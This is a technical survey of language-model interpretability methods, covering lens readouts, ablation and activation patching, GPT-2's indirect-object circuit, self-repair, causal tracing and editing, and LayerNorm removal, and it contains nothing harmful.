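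A more serious limit is that the experiment scored the lenses on predicting tokens. The J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of Sonnet 4.5, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as a strength because the lens isn't supposed to anticipate the output. By that standard, the GPT-2 result is expected. The experimenter also tested predictions of the few tokens after the next one, which is closer to the J-lens's purpose, and it lost there too. That loss is harder to dismiss, although a concept can shape a passage without being one of the next five tokens.

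Rank scores can also mislead. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of entries in the fitted matrix, the J-lens had the best rank score at 7 of 11 layers. Yet it gave only nine different top tokens across all the prompts, and all of them were filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the correct next token, so a lens can score well even if its output doesn't depend on the prompt.

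Both models are small and date from 2019, and they may compute few of the unspoken intermediate steps that the J-lens is designed to find. J-lens vectors can still be useful in small models, though. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) added them to the stream halfway through 19 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, adding a word's vector made that word the top prediction among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. This tests steering, but vectors that steer well can still give poor readings. The GPT-2 experiment shows that the logit lens is the better predictor for those two models, but whether the J-lens finds their intermediate concepts remains untested.

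### What the reviewers concluded

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the evidence for a kind of working memory compelling and considers the J-lens a useful but noisy approximation to it. He expects it to be more useful for forming hypotheses about a model's behaviour than for confirming them, and to produce many false positives.

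Nanda and two junior researchers also fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and typing errors and had moderate success with instructions to hold a concept in mind. Their experiments on rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because the model is weaker. On two-hop questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a direction for capitals, the model can add the two without taking two steps.

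The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's main proponents, call the finding a landmark but write that the paper hasn't fully demonstrated the all-or-nothing entry they consider a signature of conscious access. They also note that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. In later experiments with word lists, the model held only about six unrelated words at a time, one or two per layer. The evidence about how the residual stream works doesn't depend on whether the comparison with the brain holds.

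### Concepts without a token of their own

A J-lens readout can only contain single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. Similarly, a list of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The tokenizer also affects what a lens can find. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", and Nanda's group found these tokens in the readouts for ambiguous sentences, puns and crossword clues.

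Averaging over contexts causes another problem. Zahedi and colleagues found that the J-lens ranks a country first or second at its own token from layer 1, but ranks ordinary words from antonym and translation tasks only about 200th at layer 4. The lens tends to do worse on words with more meanings, perhaps because their effects differ between contexts and partly cancel in the average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* proposes sorting activations into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobian separately in each.

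Researchers train natural language autoencoders to describe an activation in ordinary text and then reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The descriptions are not limited to single tokens, so they can express phrases and relations between concepts. Gurnee and colleagues caution, however, that the method requires far more compute than a lens and may produce plausible statements with no basis in the activation.

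### Few varying directions near the prediction

Lenses compress thousands of dimensions into a short list of tokens. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured how many dimensions the stream uses close to its prediction, in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda first removed the unembedding direction of the predicted token from every stream, then found and removed the directions in which the remaining vectors differed most between prompts, and repeated this second step once.

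He counted the directions at each step with the participation ratio

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Four directions with equal variance give 4, while two with variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2. On prompts with a one-token answer, ten instruction-tuned models averaged 4.0 for the first group and 10.5 for the second. Together with the predicted token's own direction, that makes about 15 effective dimensions, in streams 2,880 to 8,192 wide. Wider models didn't use more. On open-ended story prompts, the first group alone rose to an average of 13.6.

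Guda calls this region the prediction interface and argues that the readout uses only a narrow part of the stream. The results support a weaker claim, because Guda counted the directions in which a set of prompts varies most. The set consisted of 14 questions, each worded 16 ways, and most had yes/no or true/false answers. A more varied set would probably give a higher count, as the story prompts did. The unembedding can respond to far more than 15 directions.

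Guda also reports that the direction of the predicted token is nearly perpendicular to the directions of greatest variance, at about 84 degrees on the one-token prompts, and suggests that models keep the two separate. But in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically makes an angle of about 89 degrees with any given axis, so this is weak evidence of separation. Still, the large angle means that researchers who look only at the directions of greatest variance can easily miss the one that determines the next token. Disturbing the rest of the stream also disrupted the text that the models generated.

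### An indirect path to the final state

In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) ran 1,024 texts through six models with up to 8 billion parameters and recorded the residual stream at each text's last token after every block. They then compared each intermediate state with the final state for the same text and with the final states for the other 1,023 texts.

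From the first block on, the intermediate state was closer to its own final state than to the average alternative. Part of this difference comes from the last token, but the difference persisted among texts that end in the same token. But many individual alternatives were still closer. By ordinary distance, five of the six models had hundreds of closer alternatives over much of their depth.

The number of closer alternatives generally fell with depth, but new ones kept appearing when the researchers compared directions. This rules out a straight path. Write $y$ for a text's own final state and $y_j$ for an alternative. The difference in squared distance is

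$$\lVert x - y_j \rVert^2 - \lVert x - y \rVert^2 = 2\,x \cdot (y - y_j) + \lVert y_j \rVert^2 - \lVert y \rVert^2$$

which is linear in $x$ because the $\lVert x \rVert^2$ terms cancel. It is positive or zero when $x$ reaches $y$. If $x$ moves towards $y$ in a straight line, the difference changes at a constant rate, so once it is positive it can't become negative again. An alternative that has fallen behind can't return to the lead. A similar argument applies to angles.

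Distance can also understate progress. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the distance to the final state barely changed while the direction moved closer to that of the final state. Let $r$ be the length of the current state relative to the final one, and $c$ the cosine of the angle between them. The squared relative distance is $r^2 + 1 - 2rc$. It equals 1 both when $r = 0.2$ and $c = 0.1$ and when $r = 0.8$ and $c = 0.4$, although the angle falls from 84 to 66 degrees. The final normalization removes most information about length, so direction matters more than distance for the logit lens.

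### Readable but unused

Information in the stream can be easy to decode and still have no effect on the output, because a researcher can measure any direction, but a later layer responds only to directions that its input weights are sensitive to. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked models that process images and text whether a picture contained a certain object. Simple linear classifiers recovered the colours, sizes and materials of other objects from the stream with near-perfect accuracy, although the question didn't require any of this information.

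The J-lens selects directions that affect the output on average, so a direction that appears in its readout may not affect the output on a particular prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when they asked the model to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

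A model can use a concept at one position and not at another, even when the concept can be decoded at both. On the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Zahedi and colleagues could read "Texas" at "Dallas" and, from layer 23, at the last token. Swapping the state at the city's position gave the new state's capital in 92% of pairs, and the equivalent swap succeeded in 98% for similar questions about countries. At the last token, the swap succeeded in at most 8% of pairs for states and 22% for countries. On the Dallas question, the last-token swap made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento", so it affected the output word but not the step from state to capital.

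The best direction for an edit also depends on its purpose. For making the last token predict a chosen capital, adding the logit lens direction worked from layer 7, while adding the J-lens direction worked only from layer 28. For changing the country that the model reasons from, the J-lens direction succeeded in 73% of pairs and the logit lens direction in 2%. J-lens vectors mostly capture effects on later positions, and no positions follow the last token. This may be why *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, which edited nearly every position, could steer models from mid-depth.

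A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the lens may have supplied the wrong direction. In the antonym and translation tasks, swaps along either lens's direction worked at most 7% of the time. But when Zahedi and colleagues copied the word's entire vector from another prompt, the answer changed in 80–88% of cases. So the model was using the word, but neither lens gave a direction that could reliably replace it.

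## What ablation and patching show about heads and MLPs

To establish what a model depends on, researchers change an internal value during a run and measure how the output changes. Lens readings and direct logit attribution cannot establish this dependence. The measured effect varies with the replacement value and with which later layers receive it.

### Removing a component

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that shouldn't carry the information of interest. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt. Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on the output at all, including any constant part that later layers use. Mean and resample ablation preserve whatever the prompts used have in common, so they test whether the model depends on the part of the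 output that varies from prompt to prompt.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, and later layers use the difference. Mean ablation sets the activation to 5, which favours neither answer. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is on the same side of 5 as the value for false statements but five times as far away. This pushes the model hard towards "false" on true statements, and strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove on false ones.

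Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. If the activation is $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, replacing it with $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the contrast and −1 swaps the two prompts' values. Zeroing the example neuron gives a dose of −5 on true statements and +5 on false ones. Mean ablation can go wrong in the same way. For a pair with activations of 5.6 and 5.4, replacing the first with the overall mean of 5 also gives a dose of −5, because the contrast is so small.

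Resample ablation at least uses a value the model actually produces on another prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) repeats the argument that zero and mean ablation both push the model too far from activations that could occur. But even a resampled value can be out of place, since the rest of the residual stream still comes from the original prompt.

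Replacing only one direction of an activation can also change the output through a component that is normally inactive, a risk that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examines. In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate differs between prompts but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output but is always zero. One prompt gives (0, 0) and the other gives (2, 0). Copying the second prompt's component along the diagonal (1, 1) into the first prompt's activation turns (0, 0) into (1, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now nonzero.

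### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching runs the model on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying an MLP layer's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests whether that output affects which landmark the model answers about. This doesn't test anything the prompts share, such as being in English or asking for a location. Patching from an Italian translation would instead find where the model represents the language.

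The direction of copying determines what patching tests. The clean prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt does not. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

The "New York" neuron from the MLP example shows why noising and denoising can disagree. The neuron fires only when both words are present, so corrupting either word stops it from firing, and noising reveals that both matter. If both words are missing, restoring just one doesn't make the neuron fire, so denoising them one at a time misses both. The reverse happens when two heads can each supply the answer alone. Noising one has no effect because the other still works, while denoising either restores the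 answer.

Denoising a late component can also make it look sufficient on its own. Its clean output already contains the results of every earlier component it depended on, so restoring only the neuron brings back "New York" without restoring either word. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against treating noising and denoising as symmetric.

### Single paths and gradient estimates

An ordinary patch affects every later layer. Path patching limits the patch to chosen connections, which separates a component's direct effect from its effect through other components. In the two-dimensional "Paris" model, removing the head's output everywhere lowers the logit difference by 3. Removing it only from the sum that reaches the unembedding lowers the difference by 0.5, and removing it only from the MLP's input lowers the difference by 2.5. In larger models, the separate effects may not add up to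 the total, because paths can interact.

Patching every component separately takes one run for each. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects from a single gradient calculation. If $y$ is the output measure, such as a logit difference, the estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $a_{\text{new}}$ is

$$\Delta y \approx (a_{\text{new}} - a) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

The estimate approximates the result of activation patching by assuming that the output changes at a constant rate. In the "Paris" model, it correctly gives a fall of 3 for removing the head, but it gives 6 for reversing the head's output. The true fall is only 3.5 because the MLP's neuron switches off halfway. The estimate can also miss an effect altogether. When only "York" is present, the "New York" neuron is off and its gradient is zero, even though restoring "New" would activate it. Heimersheim and Nanda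 recommend such approximations for speeding up a search in large models, and researchers can then check the candidates with activation patching.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is the indirect object, "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

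"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the logits to find the heads that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. For each head, it patched in the head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names, first along the direct path to the logits and then along paths to the heads already found. This identified 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Active at | Attends mainly to | What it adds |
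|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | The preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | Position of the first "John" |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | Position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | "to" | second "John" | A signal that steers attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | "to" | "Mary" | The direction for "Mary" |
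| Negative name movers | "to" | "Mary" | Roughly the opposite direction |
| Backup name movers | "to" | Varies | The direction for "Mary", if the name movers are gone |

The circuit uses all three kinds of composition. At "went", a previous-token head adds information about "John", which enters the induction heads' keys (key composition). At the second "John", the induction and duplicate-token heads then add the position of the first "John" to the residual stream. The four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") copy this information through their values to the token "to" (value composition). There it enters the queries of the three name-mover heads (query composition), which attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy her name to the output.

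Much of the information passed along this chain is about position rather than names. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences that had a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the amount it fell when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8% of that amount. The induction heads therefore play a different role here than their usual one, which is to copy the next token.

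To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the stream at each name by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers scored 98% on the same test when the sign of their OV matrix was reversed. The researchers speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which avoids a large loss when a prediction is wrong.

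The circuit consists of 26 attention heads and includes no MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer except the first left the model mostly able to do the task, but removing all the later ones together left it unable to. The circuit therefore explains how the name information moves, but not what the MLP layers contribute.

### Faithful but incomplete

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by mean-ablating each head at every position where the circuit didn't include it. They averaged activations over sentences with the same template but three different names, so the ablation kept the grammar but removed the information about which name is repeated. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

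A circuit can pass this faithfulness test and still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model has two parallel routes to the answer, either route alone is faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, then for every set of heads $K$ in the circuit the quantity

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

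should be small, meaning that circuit and model respond alike to the same damage. It was small when $K$ was a random set or a whole group. But a search for the worst case found sets with a score of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of only 0.1. But it did much worse than the larger circuit when random sets of heads or whole groups were removed, and about equally badly in the worst-case search. A test of faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the less complete circuit. The last criterion, minimality, requires every head to matter once some other set of heads is removed. Under this test, each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

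Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict where the model would fail. Since the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted between the two clauses, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name, "John", 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit, but the prediction was correct on sentences they hadn't used to find the circuit.

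### Other ablations, other prompts

How much of a model's behaviour a circuit recovers depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier circuit and patching studies and found that no two used the same method. They retested the indirect-object circuit and found that its score rose substantially when they ablated connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads. When they also distinguished between token positions, which matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they resampled whole heads instead of using mean ablation, and when they ablated at every position instead of specific ones.

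The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%, whereas averaging the two percentages gives (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%. The original 87% comes from dividing the averages. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

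Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices change the task being studied. Zero ablation tests both what makes the model output a name at all and what determines which name, while mean ablation tests only the second. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only token positions. Zeroing that connection breaks the program, but resampling it has no effect because positions are the same in every prompt. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on such models, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers used resampling to define the correct circuit, as the search methods did.

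This explains some of the variation in scores, but not why one circuit fits some sentences far better than others. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored consistently higher when the subject's name came first than when it came second, as it does in the Mary and John example.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared more prompt variants, using attribution patching to choose circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections. The circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those same sentences, while a circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the ordinary ones. A circuit that fails on the prompts used to find it may fail on other prompts because of the search method or the circuit's small size, so the second failure is weak evidence that the model uses a different mechanism there.

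The number of heads the task needs also depends on how they are selected. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) searched for the smallest set of heads whose score passes a threshold. In GPT-2 small, three heads reached 0.9, while no pair exceeded 0.466. In five models with the same design and training recipe but different random seeds, two or three heads reached 0.95. These results are consistent with the 26-head circuit, because a search for the smallest set can leave out backup heads and heads that oppose the answer.

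For larger models, the evidence is less reassuring. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), circuits built from learned features in a Gemma model had faithfulness scores of 0.07 and 0.23 on two kinds of temporarily ambiguous sentence. Another circuit in the same study scored 3.48, meaning its logit difference was more than three times the full model's. Adding features brought the scores closer to 1, though not steadily. Wang and colleagues also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, where some of the heads with a direct effect on the answer didn't attend to the two names.

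### When later layers compensate

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to supply the name. Direct logit attribution credits the name movers with most of the answer, while ablation makes them look almost dispensable. The results differ because attribution measures what the heads added on the unmodified run, and ablation measures how the whole model behaves without them.

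The S-inhibition heads, by contrast, contribute little to the logits directly, but disrupting their output changes where the name mover heads attend and sharply reduces the logit difference.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such compensation on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{logit} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

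where both changes concern the correct next token. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They resampled individual heads in several model families and found self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted better without the head.

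Part of this comes from the final normalization, which scales up what remains of the stream when removing a head has shortened it. If the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.2 and the scale factor rises by 2%, the change is

$$0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.2 = -0.004$$

and the head seems to do nothing. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the scale factor rose on 91% of tokens with resample ablation and on every token with zero ablation.

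Another part of the repair comes from MLP neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Direct attribution gives the head a score of 1, but removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but they differed between prompts. In Llama-7B, the most active neuron made up for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

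Nothing in this example detects the damage or switches on to fix it, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way. They studied true/false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the strength of the intervention on these neurons in steps and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict.

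The contributions of 68 of the 81 later components changed linearly with dose, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two further doses fairly well. Backups that switch on after a loss would instead stay flat and then jump. Of the 68, 52 sloped against the original signal, so they either had been opposing it all along or would oppose it in proportion to its strength. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested this way also responded linearly, and all seven sloped against the signal.

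The straight lines are good evidence against a switch in these cases, but they don't establish the paper's claim that all self-repair has one cause. Ahmad and colleagues selected the later directions because their output tokens were related to truth or falsity, and they studied mainly one task at one token. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, much less than Rushing and Nanda estimated for heads on ordinary text, so the mix of causes probably varies.

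Self-repair rarely hides an important component completely. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit searches only need to tell important heads from unimportant ones, and that a few heads matter far more than the rest. The risk of being misled by self-repair is greatest for borderline heads and for studies that report effect sizes from removing one head at a time.

### Tracing a fact to a layer

Patching has also shaped the debate about whether MLP layers store facts. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The method uses three runs of the model. The first processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model much less likely to predict "Seattle". The third repeats the noisy run but restores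 one internal state from the first, to measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

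Meng and colleagues then restored early states while holding the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so that effect had depended on later MLP layers. Holding attention fixed instead produced no such change. They proposed that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

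*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) tested the second step by blocking attention from the last token to chosen earlier ones in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Blocking access to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking access in earlier layers to the other words, which specify the relation, cut it by 35–45%. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

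By then, the subject's stream contains far more than the answer. Decoding it in GPT-2 XL after "Iron Man" gave tokens such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens at the subject's last token were related to the subject by an automatic measure, and switching off layers showed that most of this came from early MLP layers. In about 70% of predictions, attention heads in the upper layers then extracted the right attribute. These heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so it is too simple to say that MLPs store facts and attention only moves them.

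Other models only partly follow this pattern. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, plus an effect from early attention at the subject. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the subject's last token. Gemma-3-4B does transfer information from the subject to the last token. When Zahedi and colleagues replaced its state at "Russia" with the one for "Japan", the model gave Tokyo as the capital if the replacement was at layer 21 or earlier, but still answered Moscow if it was at layer 22 or later.

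### Does the traced layer tell us where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used the tracing results to choose which layer to edit with their method, ROME. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked this choice separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effect for that fact.

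They found no such relationship. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

Editing success near the maximum leaves little variation for tracing to predict, but Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods and measures. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to recover the true answer from a noisy subject. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

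The layer that causal tracing identifies may not be a stable property of a fact. In case studies on GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how they worded the prompt. The results also depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer by itself.

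Hase and colleagues' result is compatible with the tracing experiments, which measure where restoring a state brings back an answer. An edit can work without replacing the stored fact, because it only has to add a vector strong enough to produce a new answer. Benz and colleagues found signs of this when they used ROME at layer 17 to make GPT-2 XL output "Germany" as Elon Musk's birthplace. Before the edit, the logit lens showed nothing related to South Africa among the top ten tokens until layer 39, whereas after it, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24.

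## Experiments that change part of the block

Ablation measures what a trained model depends on, but a model may depend on a part only because the part was there throughout training. Deleting all of GPT-2's normalizations at once breaks the model irreparably, but a model that can adjust its weights to the change might work without them. To test this, researchers train or fine-tune a model with the part altered and compare it with a control that had the same training without the alteration. If the two perform equally well, the task doesn't require the part, although the original model may still use it.

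### Removing LayerNorm after training

The division by $\sigma$ in LayerNorm is the one step that researchers can't fold into the neighbouring weights. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2, extending earlier work by Heimersheim on the smallest. They replaced $\sigma$ with a constant:

$$\frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

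Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma$ over the tokens in a batch, fixed at removal. The expression is now linear apart from the constant $\beta$, so it can be merged with the next matrix.

Researchers removed GPT-2's normalizations one at a time, fine-tuning the model between removals so that the loss could recover. They started with the normalizations before the MLP layers, working from the bottom of the model to the top, then removed those in the attention layers and the one before the unembedding. They also added a penalty for differences in $\sigma$ between token positions, since large differences destabilized training once normalization no longer evened them out. An earlier version without this penalty worked for GPT-2 small but failed on the larger models. The process took 300 training steps for GPT-2 small and 800 for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL.

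On held-out web text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a loss of 2.505, compared with 2.480 for a control fine-tuned the same way with LayerNorm. This difference of 0.025 means the model without LayerNorm assigns the correct token about 2.5% less probability, as a geometric average. For the smaller models, the gap was between 0.014 and 0.067. Longer fine-tuning didn't close it, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small benefit that the other parts can't replace.

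One exception was GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm, which had a mean loss of 130 on the Pile, a more varied collection of text. Its median loss was close to the original model's, so a few sequences with enormous losses had raised the mean. When Baroni and colleagues left out sequences with tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data, such as certain control characters, the loss was 2.399, against 2.374 for the original. Normalization limits the length of the final stream and therefore how extreme the logits can become. Without it, an unfamiliar token that produces a very long vector can also produce extreme logits.

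### What became exact and what did not

Direct logit attribution divides each component's contribution by the $\sigma$ from the unmodified run. To measure how far the result is from the component's true direct effect, Baroni and colleagues subtracted each attention head's output from the final stream and recomputed the normalization. In the original GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, much larger than the 6–16% that Chlenski and colleagues found for deleted sentences. In the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as the algebra requires. But that model's heads may contribute different amounts from the original's, so its exact figures may not hold for the original.

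Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching had about the same errors with and without LayerNorm. They compared its estimates with real activation patching on 480 sentences from the indirect-object task, patching the residual stream before each block. Many researchers had blamed the errors on LayerNorm, because a change along the stream's own direction has a gradient of zero after normalization. Most of the errors must instead come from the other nonlinear steps, which are the softmax in attention and the activation function in the MLP layers.

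### Neurons that adjust confidence

Removing LayerNorm also tests a proposed function for "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer. These neurons have large output vectors but change all the logits by almost the same amount. An equal change to every logit cancels in the softmax, so the neurons appear to have little effect under direct logit attribution. They could still affect the output by increasing the residual stream's norm, because the final normalization then scales down everything else in the stream.

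We can add a third coordinate, which no unembedding direction uses, to the final stream (1, 3) from the "Paris" example. When this coordinate is 0, the root mean square is 1.826, so the lead of "Paris" over "London" after RMSNorm is 2 / 1.826 = 1.095 and "Paris" has a probability of 75%. A neuron that writes 5 to the third coordinate makes the model less certain without favouring either city, because it raises the root mean square to 3.416, which reduces the lead to 0.586 and the probability to 64%.

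If $\sigma$ were replaced by a constant, the third coordinate would have no effect. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with and without LayerNorm. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages increased the original model's loss but made no difference in the model without LayerNorm, as the explanation predicts.

The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues doubt that three silenced neurons can fully explain the overconfidence.

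### Extreme values at the first token

Removing LayerNorm also changed the residual stream at the first token of a text. In GPT-2 Medium, the stream vector at that position normally grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times the length at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between roughly 300 and 500. The penalty on uneven positions encouraged this, but it also happened in runs without the penalty.

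These vectors are long because of massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Massive activations differ from the outlier coordinates that Adam tends to produce, which are unusually large at nearly every token, but the same coordinate can show both. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that coordinates 1806 and 1423 of a large Qwen3 model exceed 1,000 at the first token, and that coordinate 1423 is also unusually large at most other tokens.

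Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through the layers of several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers write them to the residual stream, where they remain until one or more layers near the end cancel them with values of similar size and opposite sign. In all seven models they tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. The choice of token matters so little because causal masking lets the first position attend only to itself, so attention there applies the same linear map on every prompt. Periods and newlines can also develop massive activations, because in some early heads they attend mostly to themselves.

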